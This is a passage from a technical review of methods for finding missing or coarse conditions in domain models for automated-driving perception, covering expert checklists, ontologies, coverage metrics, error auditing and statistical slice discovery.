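The CV-HAZOP team tested its checklist on stereo vision, in which an algorithm estimates distance by matching the images from two cameras. Six experts reviewed the 947 entries. They judged 552 irrelevant to the task and 289 relevant, and could not decide on the other 106 from the images alone. They then searched three public image collections for the relevant hazards and outlined the areas where they found them.

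Six stereo algorithms had higher error rates inside the areas the experts had outlined than in the images as a whole. The difference was statistically significant for the algorithms taken together, though one showed only a tendency in the same direction. As a control, the team placed boxes of the same size at random in the same images, and the error rates there did not differ significantly from those for whole images. The higher error rates were therefore related to the places the experts had picked rather than the size of the areas.

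So the experts had listed real causes of error. The experiment cannot show what they left out, because the evaluators measured errors only where a checklist entry applied. Many entries also remain untested, since all three collections lacked most effects of multiple light sources, the medium and the sensor. None of the six algorithms was a neural network. They all matched image patches by hand-written rules, and a learned detector may have trouble with other things.

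Zendel and colleagues hope that testers can drive "the right 100 km" instead of a million. Such a large reduction would require an almost complete checklist, and their experiment does not establish whether theirs is.

### Building an ontology

An ontology has more structure than a checklist. It is a machine-readable description of the kinds of things in a domain, their properties and the relations between them. *Using ontologies for dataset engineering in automotive AI applications*, by Herrmann, Witt and colleagues, proposes a domain analysis method for building an ontology for automated vehicle perception. The team, from Bosch, Valeo, Stellantis and the data company Understand AI, wants to record expert knowledge in a form that people can read and programs can process. Their ontology includes features that matter only because a neural network interprets the images. They demonstrated the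 method by creating a synthetic test dataset for a case similar to the Euro NCAP tests.

Ontologies of driving conditions are usually hierarchical. Weather divides into rain, snow and fog, and rain into light, moderate and heavy. This makes gaps easier to see, because a reviewer who finds three grades of rain and only one of fog will ask why. Connected Places Catapult's *Design considerations for ODD ontology* (2020), which grew out of a British database of test scenarios, suggests adding the value "other" at each level. With "other" among its poses, the pedestrian model would at least have a place for the wheelchair user. But "other" would be so coarse that a single image of somebody on an electric scooter would count as covering it.

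The top levels of the hierarchy also influence where experts look. Germany's PEGASUS project sorted driving scenarios into six layers: road layout, infrastructure, temporary changes, moving objects, environmental conditions and digital information. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (Felske, Redenius and colleagues, 2025) found that this scheme did not suit farm machines, whose speed and path depend on whether they are threshing or seeding, and added a seventh layer for the work process. An expert could have carefully filled in the original six layers without being asked about the work process.

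Felske and colleagues also check their ODD repeatedly against scenarios built from the seven layers, to make it complete and consistent. The check can catch a condition that appears in the scenarios but not in the ODD. However, both come from the same use case, so a condition missing from the use case can be missing from both.

An ontology draws on expert knowledge, existing taxonomies and a description of the use case. Building one is a good way to find values that are missing or too coarse, and it finds missing dimensions if a published taxonomy already lists them. It can also expose a wrong constraint, because writing the constraint as an explicit relation lets a reviewer challenge it. It does not reveal wrong frequencies, because a list of kinds of weather, for example, does not include how often each occurs.

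### Working from the system's design

Triggering events depend on the system, so it makes sense to consult its design. *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions* (Expósito Jiménez, Martin and colleagues, 2023) does this for an automatic emergency brake on a test robot called SPIDER. Four lidars, sensors that measure distance with laser light, scan the surroundings. Software combines their data into a map of occupied space, and the robot brakes if an object comes closer than a calculated minimum distance.

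The team began with a deliberately simple ODD, a one-way road in clear weather with dry asphalt and a stationary object at the end. It then built a database of possible triggering conditions from an annex to ISO 21448 and a British taxonomy, and added the conditions to the ODD one at a time. For each condition, the team asked whether it would affect the sensing, the algorithms that interpret the sensor data, the decision or the brakes.

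Heavy snow could shorten the lidars' range until the robot detects an object too late. In heavy fog, which the team defined as visibility below 200 metres, the lidars could register droplets as obstacles and the robot could brake unnecessarily. Heavy rain reduces the tyres' grip. At 50 km/h, with a response time of one second and a deceleration of 5 m/s², the team's formula gives a minimum distance of about 40 metres. If the wet road halved the deceleration to 2.5 m/s², the robot would need about 65 metres, but it would still wait until the object was 40 metres away before reacting.

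The analysis draws on a description of the design, an ODD, a taxonomy and the developers' judgement. It can show that the domain model lacks a dimension, as it did with friction, or that a value needs grading by intensity. But Expósito Jiménez and colleagues take their candidates from the taxonomy and use the design to sort them, so the developers never see a condition that the taxonomy lacks. Adding conditions one at a time makes causes easier to trace, but it misses conditions that are dangerous only in combination and doesn't test any constraints. The worksheet does rate how often each condition occurs, in broad classes. That may prompt somebody to question an assumed frequency, but the rating is itself an expert's guess.

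A developer could also start from each component and ask what would make it fail. For the pedestrian detector's camera, the answers would soon include raindrops on the lens and low sun, whether or not a taxonomy lists them.

### MoSAFE: reasoning backwards from a collision

MoSAFE, a method from the University of Waterloo and the car-parts supplier DENSO, starts with hazardous behaviour of the whole vehicle. In its main example, a car travelling at 15 m/s approaches a stationary vehicle 117.5 metres ahead. Normally, the car brakes gently for 15 seconds and stops five metres short. A short interruption in braking does no harm because the car can brake harder afterwards. By MoSAFE's calculations, interruptions totalling less than 1.97 seconds cannot cause a collision in this scenario, and a crash in the highest injury class requires interruptions totalling more than 3.57 seconds.

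They then worked backwards through the design, finding each component's *weakest precondition*, the broadest set of inputs that would produce the harmful output. The car stops braking when its tracking software loses the vehicle ahead. The tracker drops an object only after several missed detections in a row, so it can compensate for some of the detector's misses but never adds any. At ten images per second, the approach spans 150 images. If the detector misses the vehicle in fewer than 19 of them, the misses cannot cause a collision, provided the distance and speed measurements are otherwise correct.

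Experts can use this to decide which conditions to include in the model. In this scenario, a glint that spoils three images is harmless by itself, but dirt on the windscreen can last for the whole approach and spoil all 150.

MoSAFE also sorts conditions by whether they affect what the sensors register and whether they affect how a failure turns into harm. For example, an obstacle's colour can affect the camera image but not the stopping distance, while friction affects only the stopping distance. This helps with the question that the road-friction experiment left open. A team doesn't need friction as a dimension when testing whether a camera detects a child, but does need it to work out how many missed images the car can tolerate.

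The backward reasoning stops at the neural network, because nobody can write down the set of images that make it miss a vehicle. MoSAFE then divides the driving conditions using an existing ontology and estimates from tests how often the harmful pattern of errors occurs in each part. Its developers argue that identifying the triggering conditions may be neither feasible nor necessary. A miss may depend on image noise or the general look of a scene, which are hard to describe, and the measured rate is enough for a safety argument.

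That is right as long as the unnamed conditions appear in the test images about as often as they do on the road, but the method does not detect a mismatch.

MoSAFE takes models of the vehicle and its software, a list of hazardous behaviours, an ontology and, for the last step, test data. It can find missing dimensions that affect the outcome of a failure, such as friction or gradient, and show where a value is too coarse to separate harmless cases from harmful ones. It cannot find conditions that are missing from the ontology if they affect only the image, and it has no procedure for finding false constraints. Errors in the frequencies also affect the result, because the method multiplies the error rate under each set of conditions by how often those conditions occur.

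### Restrictive and permissive ODDs

Even careful analysts will leave something out, and the wording of the ODD decides how the omission counts. A *restrictive* ODD lists what the system may encounter and excludes everything else. A *permissive* ODD lists what is forbidden and includes the rest. Both draw on an ontology, which supplies the terms. Connected Places Catapult sets out the consequences:

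| Condition | Restrictive ODD | Permissive ODD |
|---|---|---|
| Listed in the ODD | inside | outside |
| Not listed, but in the ontology | outside | inside |
| Not listed and not in the ontology | outside | undefined |

The ODD "urban streets, day and night, any weather" includes wheelchair users only if one reads it permissively and the ontology has a term for them. Without the term, nobody can tell whether the designers meant the car to handle wheelchair users. If the ODD is restrictive, it is clear that the car was never designed for them.

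That clarity is useful after an accident, when people argue about responsibility, but it does little to prevent one. Connected Places Catapult suggests that an ODD should contain only conditions that the vehicle can predict before committing to them. Its example of an unreasonable ODD covers multi-lane highways but excludes being overtaken. A restrictive ODD that excludes wheelchair users by not mentioning them is unreasonable in the same way, because a car on a city street cannot predict that nobody will cross in a wheelchair. We also cannot rely on the car to detect that it has left its ODD. The monitor for this has its own specification, and if its designers used the same ontology, it has no category for the condition it needs to detect.

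The distinction also disappears when a program selects tests. Connected Places Catapult imagines an ontology with the elements A to Z. A restrictive ODD that allows C to Y and a permissive one that forbids A, B and Z produce the same database query, for scenarios that contain none of A, B and Z. The ontology has no element for a wheelchair, so the query can't filter it out. The restrictive ODD formally excludes wheelchairs, but the search would still return a scenario containing one as a valid test. If the database has no such scenario, the results won't show that one is missing.

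Suppose somebody notices the omission and adds wheelchair users to the ontology. An existing permissive ODD now allows them automatically, though nobody has designed the system for them. An existing restrictive ODD excludes them, so the search leaves out the new scenarios with wheelchair users, whom the car may still meet on the road. Connected Places Catapult concludes that neither kind of ODD protects against such errors. It recommends tying each ODD to one version of the ontology and using a tool that shows how an update changes the ODD's meaning.

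The *OpenODD Concept Paper*, from the industry association ASAM, requires every ODD to state only a few things, and the choice between the two modes is one of them. A blank permissive ODD allows everything in the ontology, and a blank restrictive one allows nothing. The modes help ensure that every attribute in the ontology counts as inside or outside the ODD. ASAM regards this as completeness relative to the ontology, but accepts that the ontology itself can never be exhaustive. The permissive mode can also allow conditions that nobody intended, such as lanes 1.5 metres wide, which are too narrow for an ordinary car.

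Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language*, use the restrictive mode and a template in which some entries have no default. Someone writing an ODD cannot finish it without stating, for example, whether traffic keeps left or right. This is a good safeguard against forgetting an entry on the template, but it can't catch a condition that the template lacks.

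### Does a human description fit a neural network?

All these methods describe the world in terms natural to people, such as fog, rain and children. Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, a position paper for the SAFECOMP conference, object that a network works on arrays of numbers and that its effective domain is fundamentally different from ours. An engineer can design a pump for a range of temperatures and fit a sensor that detects when the temperature leaves that range. A human operator understands the surroundings in roughly the same way as the designers. Neither safeguard applies to a learned component. They argue that relying too heavily on a human-centred description will therefore create false confidence and let safety problems go unnoticed. Refining the description or adding data will "at best" fill a few more gaps, perhaps at a cost out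 of proportion to the benefit.

One example is a mural that an object detector labelled as a bus. Another is the fatal 2018 collision in Tempe, Arizona, where an automated test car kept reclassifying a woman pushing a bicycle across the road.

Ryan and McDermid propose starting with the human description, training the network, and then examining it to find out where it works. For each gap, engineers would first look for a safeguard elsewhere in the system, and would retrain only if the gap was serious and they had no better remedy. Ryan and McDermid note that someone has to translate the network's internal model into real-world terms, and that each round of retraining may change that model. They are unsure how feasible the approach is.

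A defender of human-centred models can answer that the two descriptions serve different purposes. People decide what a car must cope with, and wheelchair users belong on that list however a network represents them. Regulators and drivers also have to understand the system's limits. Even a gap found inside the network has to be described in human terms before anyone can photograph it, simulate it or keep the car away from it. The University of York, where Ryan and McDermid work, itself advises in its guidance *1.1.2 Defining the operating environment* that an ODD should define all conditions that might affect safe behaviour.

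Their examples also support the objection less than they seem to. "Person pushing a bicycle" is an ordinary human category. The pedestrian model lacks this value, but a reviewer can spot that kind of gap. The mural is also easy to describe, although it is much easier to think of after seeing the mistake.

This reply shows that a human description is necessary, but Ryan and McDermid are probably right that it isn't sufficient. Experts can say that fog matters, but that doesn't tell them how dense it must be before a particular network begins to fail, or whether the network fails instead on a pattern of paving stones that no person would find difficult. The CV-HAZOP experiment gives some evidence that human categories match real difficulties, but only for hand-written algorithms.

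### How much experts miss

Evidence could partly settle this dispute. The objection would be much weaker if experts' lists contained nearly all the conditions that later caused failures. No published study appears to measure what share of these conditions experts list for perception systems, or how closely experts agree when they analyse the same system separately.

In the CV-HAZOP study, several analysts covered each location before they compared notes. Their separate lists would have shown how much they agreed, but the team reported only the merged result. In the stereo experiment, the evaluators divided the hazards among themselves, so there is no measure of agreement there either.

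The overlap between analysts' lists would be worth publishing because it allows a rough estimate of how many conditions they all missed. Biologists use the same calculation, called capture–recapture, to estimate animal populations. Suppose one analyst lists 60 relevant conditions and another lists 50, with 30 on both lists. The second analyst found half of the first one's conditions. If the second analyst also found half of all relevant conditions, there are about 100 in total. Together the two analysts found 80, so about 20 are missing.

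The calculation assumes that the analysts think independently and that every condition is equally easy to find. Colleagues who trained on the same taxonomies tend to list the same conditions, which makes the estimate of missing conditions too low. If their lists were identical, the estimate would be zero, even if both analysts had overlooked wheelchairs.

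## Comparing the model with recorded scenes

A camera records whatever passes in front of it, so recordings can contain conditions that no analyst listed. A team can find gaps in its domain model by checking how much of the recordings the model can describe. Checking how much of the model appears in the recordings reveals gaps in the data instead.

### Coverage in two directions

De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024) define metrics for both directions in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*. They sort recorded driving into scenario categories, such as "another vehicle cuts in", and add tags for details, such as "truck". The tags should come from the ODD.

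Tag coverage measures how much of the model appears in the data. If N(L, C) is the number of recorded scenarios in category C that have tag L, then

Tag coverage(n) = Σ min(n, N(L, C)) / (n × number of tags × number of categories),

where the sum runs over every combination of a tag and a category. The team chooses n, the number of examples it wants of each combination. Examples beyond n add nothing, so ten thousand cut-ins by cars cannot make up for a lack of cut-ins by trucks.

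Time coverage measures how much of the data the model can describe. If M(t) is the number of scenarios under way at instant t, then

Time coverage(n) = Σ min(n, M(t)) / (n × number of instants),

where the sum runs over all recorded instants. For n = 1, this is the share of recorded time in which at least one category applies. De Gelder and colleagues add actor coverage, the share of relevant road users who take part in at least one scenario. "Relevant" might mean everyone who comes within 50 metres of the car. A stricter version also checks whether a scenario includes them for the whole time they are that close.

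They tried the metrics on HighD, a collection of drone footage from six places on German motorways, using ten categories and 18 tags. Each of the 180 combinations occurred at least ten times, so tag coverage for n = 10 was 100 per cent. For n = 100, their counts give 96.6 per cent, because nine combinations occurred fewer than 100 times.

Time coverage for n = 1 was only about 75 per cent. The rest of the time, there were no other vehicles, or they did nothing that the ten categories describe. Adding the category "no leading vehicle" would raise coverage to 100 per cent. Actor coverage pointed to further gaps. For example, no category gives a main role to a vehicle two lanes away, or to a lorry that follows too closely while the car keeps its lane.

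A team can also reach full time coverage without learning anything. De Gelder and colleagues warn that the two categories "driving on motorway" and "driving on a non-motorway road" would together cover every instant. Software that detects scenarios where there are none also raises time coverage. Narrower categories make gaps easier to see, but each then has fewer examples, which lowers tag coverage. Scoring high on both metrics is therefore hard, and de Gelder and colleagues leave open what score is good enough.

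### A missing dimension at 100 per cent coverage

Suppose a team has recorded 200 people crossing the road at a junction. Its model has three categories (pedestrians, joggers and cyclists) and four tags (day, night, dry and wet). All twelve combinations occur, so tag coverage for n = 1 is 100 per cent. Six of the 200 people use wheelchairs or electric scooters and fit no category, so actor coverage is 194/200, or 97 per cent. The team looks at the six, adds the missing categories and records a few more examples of each.

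Both metrics are now 100 per cent. But ten of the 200 people are children half hidden behind parked vans, and the model still has no dimension for occlusion. Each of these children fits the category "pedestrian" and has tags for the time of day and the road surface, so they count as fully described. Actor coverage can reveal a missing value, because some people then fit no category, but it usually cannot reveal a missing dimension, because everyone still fits a category.

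Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, give a real example of high coverage despite a missing condition. They used RailSem19, a public collection of 8,500 images taken from trains and trams. Their labels formed 714 pairs, of which 712 appeared in the data, giving 99.7 per cent coverage. The weather labels were sunny, rainy and cloudy, with none for fog.

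Sahu and Carlan then added artificial fog to the test images of a network that identifies the track and its surroundings pixel by pixel. The average overlap between the areas the network marked and the true areas fell from 57.7 to 43.9 per cent. Real fog might have a larger or smaller effect, but the network was clearly sensitive to it. Sahu and Carlan had to think of fog themselves because the coverage figure did not identify it as a missing condition.

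### Class labels in place of scene descriptions

Gladisch and colleagues had to use class labels in place of scene descriptions when they measured the coverage of Cityscapes. They counted a class as present in an image if it covered more than 50 pixels, and they repeated the analysis on Audi's larger AEV dataset.

| Dataset | Images | Yes-or-no dimensions | Pairs of values | Pairs covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
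| Cityscapes, training | 2,307 | 34 | 2,244 | 89.8% |
| Cityscapes, validation | 464 | 34 | 2,244 | 82.9% |
| AEV | 10,557 | 38 | 2,812 | 96.4% |

The Cityscapes percentages are less informative about streets than they seem, because three of the labels (for the recording car itself, licence plates and areas outside the region of interest) had the same value in every training image. A label that never varies misses at least half of its pairs with every other label. These three therefore account for at least 195 of the roughly 229 missing pairs, and without them the other 31 classes would reach about 98 per cent. The absence of tunnels from the validation images is a real gap, but it accounts for only 63 missing pairs and lowers the percentage by 2.8 points, compared with 8.7 points for the three constant labels.

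AEV scores higher, and all of its labels appear at least once. Of its 703 pairs of classes, 602 occur in all four combinations of present and absent, and the other 101 lack one. Gladisch and colleagues found the most missing combinations for "rain dirt", "speed bumper" and "ego car". A team can use a list of missing combinations to plan its next recordings, after removing those that result from how the images were labelled.

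Later work describes scenes in more detail. In *What Did I Learn?*, Braat, Buermann and colleagues (2025) converted driving data from the NuPlan collection into knowledge graphs, whose nodes represent things such as lanes, crossings and vehicles and whose links represent the relations between them. A class label records that a car and a crossing are both in the picture, while a graph can also record that the car is in the lane leading to the crossing. The team searched 72,480 scenes from Boston and 179,144 from Singapore for nine patterns, such as entering a roundabout, and labelled scenes that matched none of them "unknown".

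Braat and colleagues also calculate a competence score for each scene. They divide the number of training scenes with the same patterns by the number they want, cap the result at one, and multiply it by one minus the scene's complexity. A scene with 50 of 100 desired examples and a complexity of 0.4 scores 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. They report that the score correlates with the performance of a trained trajectory planner, so this kind of coverage seems related to how well a system works.

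Reviewers can start looking for gaps in the scenes labelled "unknown", but the patterns are broad. A half-hidden child on a straight road matches "straight road", so the scene would not count as unknown. The graphs also have no nodes for weather or light. Software can instead group recordings by similarity, without human-written patterns, but it still needs a list of features to compare. The review *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) concludes that these methods' coverage depends on whether that list is complete.

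### Scenes that the model explains badly

A team is more likely to notice occlusion if it also checks which of the detector's results the model fails to explain. In *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*, Adee, Gansch and colleagues (2023) turned this idea into a method and tried it on a lidar system that detects vehicles.

Experts first draw a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows run from each condition to whatever it influences. The lidar system's network had seven variables. Weather affects the road surface and illumination, which affect reflections. Reflections, occlusion and truncation (when part of an object lies outside the field of view) affect whether the detector misses the object.

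A program then calculates the probabilities by counting cases in the training data. If 400 objects were largely occluded, with no reflection or truncation, and the detector missed 100 of them, the probability of a miss under those conditions is 25 per cent.

Next, the program takes each object in a separate test set and looks up the probability of what actually happened. Suppose the detector missed a fully visible car, which according to the network happens in 1 per cent of such cases. The program compares this with M training objects, of which some had a less probable outcome and some an equally probable one. The p-value, roughly the share of outcomes at least as improbable, then lies in the range

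from lower / (M + 1) to (lower + equal + 1) / (M + 1).

With 999 training objects, of which 20 are lower and 10 are equal, the range is 2.0 to 3.1 per cent. The whole range is below the significance level of 5 per cent, so the miss counts as one surprising result. If the range includes 5 per cent, the result counts in part. For example, a range of 4 to 6 per cent counts as half.

The program adds up these counts for each scene and selects the scene if the total exceeds 5 per cent of the number of objects in it. In a scene with 30 objects, two surprising results are enough. Experts look at each selected scene and either name a condition that the network lacks or attribute the scene to chance. If they name a condition, they add it to the network, recalculate the probabilities and repeat the test. The condition passes if the program now selects fewer scenes, but the experts still decide whether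 to accept it.

Adee and colleagues used recordings from four lidars on the roof of a test car, made mostly on European motorways. They randomly assigned 80 per cent of the data to the training set and the rest to the test set. In the test for surprising misses, two experts examined 62 selected scenes. They found a possible new condition in 33 and attributed the other 29 to chance. They named traffic density and vehicle dimensions most often, 20 times each, and cars loaded on a trailer five times. They also named labelling errors eight times, but these are faults in the data rather than conditions on the road.

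The team then changed the network in several ways and counted the selected scenes again:

| Change to the network | Change in selected scenes | Experts' conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic density affects misses | −24.5% | accepted |
| Traffic density affects occlusion | −49.5% | accepted |
| Traffic density affects reflections | +7.8% | rejected |
| Motorway or urban setting affects misses | −4.2% | inconclusive |
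| Vehicle activity (such as parked or moving) affects misses | +29.0% | rejected |
| Truncation no longer affects misses | +0.5% | inconclusive |

The result for the urban setting was inconclusive because the data contained 199,645 points from motorways and only 863 from urban roads. (The paper's description of the data as "around twenty thousand instances" looks like a slip.)

Traffic density is the method's main success, but it was already a known condition. The recordings had labels for it, and Adee and colleagues mention it in their introduction as a possible influence on lidar. The case study therefore shows that the method can restore a known condition that the experts left out of their first draft. The cars on trailers are a better example of discovery, because a list of vehicle types could easily omit them, but the team had no labels for them and could not test whether they mattered.

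Adee and colleagues also concede that traffic density may be a proxy for a third condition that nobody has identified. Their method works best when the test data contains rare scenes that are missing from the training data, and a random split does not ensure this.

Even so, examining surprising misses is much more efficient than examining random images. In the earlier calculation, half-hidden children made up 2 per cent of the images in a cell but 45 per cent of the detector's misses. Experts who examined 20 of the misses would see a van in about nine. The method is weaker where misses are common. If a detector misses 40 per cent of pedestrians in fog, another miss in fog is not surprising, so the experts may never see the scene, even if something other than fog caused the miss.

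Adee's thesis *Model Based System Analysis Techniques to Determine Propagation Paths of Functional Insufficiencies*, which includes this case study, gives an example of a value that is too coarse. The detector missed only slightly more vehicles in scenes labelled "rainy" than in sunny ones, so someone who looked only at the network's probabilities might conclude that rain hardly matters. Adee attributes the small difference to the light rain in the recordings and asks for data from heavy rain.

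### Checking a training set against two ontologies

Developers can also check a training set against an ontology before training a classifier. In a project on recognising emergency vehicles, Vonderhaar, Elvira and colleagues (*Towards Robust Training Datasets for Machine Learning with Ontologies*, 2024) used one ontology for the content of the images and another for their quality.

They built the content ontology from KBpedia, a knowledge base that combines Wikipedia with six other sources, and divided emergency vehicles into six kinds, including ambulances, police vehicles and tow trucks. They found no comparable source for image quality, so they compiled that ontology from research papers. It covers contrast, illumination, occlusion, resolution and four kinds of blur, one of which is haze. Most of these are graded. Occlusion, for example, can be absent, low, medium or high. They labelled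 every image for both content and quality and used database queries to count the examples of each entry.

To test whether the gaps matter, the researchers trained three detectors on 504 images each. One training set was complete, one had no tow trucks and one had no haze.

| Training set | Tow trucks recognised | Vehicles in haze recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 15 of 16 | 10 of 15 |
| Without tow trucks | 0 of 16 | not applicable |
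| Without haze | not applicable | 6 of 15 |

The result for tow trucks is clear but unsurprising, since a detector cannot learn a class without examples. The result for haze is more relevant to hidden factors, because the vehicles were familiar and only the conditions had changed. But a difference of four images in fifteen could easily be due to chance, and even the complete set contained only 20 hazy images.

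Vonderhaar and colleagues created both gaps themselves, so the queries were bound to find them. Their quality ontology has no entries for rain, snow or reflections, though they list these as useful additions. A training set with only dry-weather images would therefore pass the check.

They also describe an earlier project by others that built an ontology of pedestrians from sources including Google Books and Google News, then trained one detector on data that included wheelchair users and another on data that didn't. Text is useful here because people write about wheelchair users even if nobody has photographed them for a dataset. It is less likely to help with conditions that people rarely write about, such as an overexposed image.

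### What recordings leave out

Recordings are useful for finding wrong constraints. A single photograph of a wet street without a reflection disproves the rule that wet streets always show one, as long as the software reports the image instead of discarding it as invalid. The team can also use recordings to correct assumed frequencies, but only if it records where and when the cars will operate.

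Teams often choose their recordings to fit the model. Gladisch and colleagues suggest giving data gatherers the planned tests as guidelines and designing test drives around the missing combinations. This fills known gaps efficiently, but a crew sent to film snow at night has no reason to look for wheelchair users if the model omits them. Vonderhaar and colleagues found their images by searching the web for "emergency vehicle" or for individual terms from their ontology, so a kind of vehicle missing from the ontology could appear only by luck. To find gaps in a model, a team should include recordings made for another purpose, or at least without consulting the model.

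The choice of recording location has the same effect. HighD contains only cars and trucks on motorways, so even full time-based coverage could not reveal that the categories lack pedestrians. For this reason, De Gelder and colleagues distinguish coverage from completeness, which is whether the driving data contain all relevant details of the ODD. They leave measuring completeness to future research. They add that a vehicle must cope with the conditions it meets, which may differ from those in the ODD.

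A condition can appear in the recordings but be missing from the labels. Annotators instructed to mark each person will label a half-hidden child "person" like any other. The occlusion is visible in the image, but the software that calculates coverage uses only the labels. To find such conditions, a team can ask annotators to note anything unusual in a free-text field. It can also have somebody without the model's list of conditions describe a sample of the images, then check which descriptions have no equivalent in the model.

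Vision-language models, which can describe an image or answer questions about it, make this much less work. A team that adds a dimension could relabel the whole collection without having people go through it. Asking for an open description of the scene may also reveal things that nobody listed, which yes-or-no questions cannot do.

Labelling errors matter most for rare conditions. Suppose one image in a thousand shows a wheelchair user, and the labelling model recognises 95 per cent of them but also wrongly reports a wheelchair user in 1 per cent of the other images. It would report wheelchair users in 1,094 of 100,000 images, but only 95 of those images would contain one. If the team used these labels unchecked, it could count wheelchair users as covered based on images that contain none. People could check the 1,094 images in a day or two. The five wheelchair users the model missed are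 harder to find, and if they are half hidden or badly lit, the detector may miss them too.

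## Finding missing conditions in the classifier's errors

If all the images in a cell are equally hard for the detector, its misses should be spread randomly among them. If many of the misses share a property that is rare in the other images, that property may be a hidden factor. This evidence comes from the detector's errors, so experts don't have to predict which conditions will cause them, but someone still has to recognise what the misses have in common.

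### Twelve misses in forty backlit images

Suppose one cell of the pedestrian model contains 400 images, and the detector misses the child in 20 of them. An engineer looks through the misses, notices that the sun is often behind the child, and asks annotators to mark whether each of the 400 images is backlit.

| Images | Number | Misses | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backlit | 40 | 12 | 30% |
| Not backlit | 360 | 8 | 2.2% |
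| Whole cell | 400 | 20 | 5% |

If backlight made no difference, the 20 misses would be a random draw from the 400 images, and about two of them would be backlit. The probability that exactly k are backlit would be

P(k) = C(40, k) × C(360, 20 − k) / C(400, 20),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Fisher's exact test adds up these probabilities from k = 12 to k = 20. The result is 1.4 × 10⁻⁸, or about one in 70 million, so the uniformity hypothesis is false for this cell.

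Engineers usually test many candidate factors, and some will look important by chance. Suppose they test 200 that have no effect, each present in 40 of the images. A candidate with five or more misses among its 40 images would pass the usual 5 per cent significance level. The probability of this happening by chance is 3.9 per cent, so about eight of the 200 would appear to matter. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which lowers it to 0.00025. A candidate then needs at least nine of the 20 misses, and backlight still passes easily with twelve. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of false findings among those reported, which suits a search whose results people will check anyway.

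The engineer who noticed the sun while looking through the misses has also tried many candidate conditions, even if she never wrote them down. She should confirm the finding on new images, using annotators who don't know which images the detector missed.

In a set of 50 images, a factor present in 2 per cent of them appears only once. Even if the detector misses that image and no other, the probability of this by chance is 1 in 50, 80 times the corrected significance level. With 400 images, the test has a reasonable chance of identifying the factor from the earlier calculation, half-hidden children, whom the detector misses 40 per cent of the time instead of 1 per cent. A typical result would be eight such children, three of them missed, and four misses among the other 392 images. The probability of that by chance is about 0.00018, just below the corrected significance level.

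### Hidden stratification in medical images

Some of the early evidence comes from medicine, where one diagnosis can cover several kinds of case. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) use the term "hidden stratification" for unrecognised subsets of this kind in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. A network may do badly on these subsets while its average performance looks good. The researchers tried three ways of finding these subsets.

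In *schema completion*, an expert lists the subsets in advance and labels the test images accordingly. A radiologist did this for 643 hip fractures. The network found 98.1 per cent of all fractures, but only 91.1 per cent of those in the neck of the thigh bone and 90.0 per cent of the subtle ones. These figures imply that it missed about 12 fractures, about seven of them in the neck of the bone, although such fractures were only 13 per cent of the total. The method has the same weakness as a domain model, because a subset that the expert leaves off the list stays hidden.

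*Error auditing* starts with a review of the classifier's mistakes. A radiologist reviewed the errors of a network trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. Many of the collapsed lungs it had missed were in images without a chest drain, the tube used to treat the condition. He labelled the drains in the test set and found them in 80 per cent of the images showing a collapsed lung. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the network scored 0.94 on cases with a drain, 0.77 on those without and 0.87 overall. It seems to have learned to recognise the treatment, so it did worst on untreated patients, who are in the most danger.

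For *algorithmic measurement*, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues grouped the test images by the network's internal features and compared groups with high and low error rates. Drains appeared in 17 per cent of the high-error group and 84 per cent of the low-error group, a difference that a reviewer would probably notice. The method failed on X-rays of limbs. Metal implants and degenerative joint disease were each about equally common in the two groups, even though the network scored 0.98 on images with implants and only 0.76 on those with degenerative disease. Part of the lower score came from the labels, which marked only 60 per cent of the degenerative cases as abnormal. An auditor should therefore check the labels before looking for a hidden factor.

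### A plot that pointed to cyclists

Error auditing can also begin with a plot. Analysts examining a network for automated driving plotted the size of each pedestrian in the image against intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the predicted and true outlines divided by the area they cover together. Larger pedestrians generally scored better, but a few large ones scored badly. The analysts' software let them select those points and open the images. Some showed people riding bicycles, which suggested that the network did not detect cyclists well enough.

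Size was the obvious explanation for a low score, so the useful cases were those that size could not explain. The plot only suggests that the network detects cyclists less well than walkers of similar size, because the box contained no cyclists whom the network had detected well. To test this hypothesis, the analysts would have to label all the cyclists and compare their scores with those of walkers of similar size. If it held, a model that listed only "pedestrian" would need a separate value for cyclists. The ten-dimension model already lists cyclists as a pose.

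### Searching for weak groups automatically

Nobody can look through 20,000 misses this way, so slice discovery uses a program to search for groups of inputs, called slices, that have a high error rate and something in common. The inputs need something in common because a group of all the misses would have an error rate of 100 per cent without helping to explain them.

The search is straightforward if every image has a row of labels. Slice Finder, a tool described in *CASPER* (2026), can either train a decision tree, which divides the data into groups that don't overlap, or test different combinations of labels for significance. The second method allows groups to overlap, so a backlit cyclist can count towards both "backlit" and "cyclist".

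Driving images rarely have enough labels. Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, generate them with CLIP, a foundation model (a large network trained for general use) that scores how well a text fits an image. Experts first list the dimensions and values, and CLIP chooses the best-fitting value for each image. A search program called SliceLine then tries every value and every pair of values and gives each slice the score

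α × (e_S − e) / e − (1 − α) × (N − n) / n.

Here e_S is the error rate in the slice, e the overall error rate, n the number of images in the slice and N the total number of images. With α = 0.95, the value used in the experiments, the 40 backlit images score 0.95 × 5 − 0.05 × 9 = 4.3. A slice of 200 images with an error rate of 7 per cent would score only 0.33.

CLIP makes mistakes, and these can hide a weakness. Suppose only 60 per cent of the images it labels "backlit" really are, while 98 per cent of its "not backlit" labels are correct. The detector's true miss rates of 30 and 2.2 per cent would then appear as 18.9 and 2.8 per cent. Gannamaneni and colleagues estimate the true rate with

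(a × q − b × (1 − p)) / (p + q − 1),

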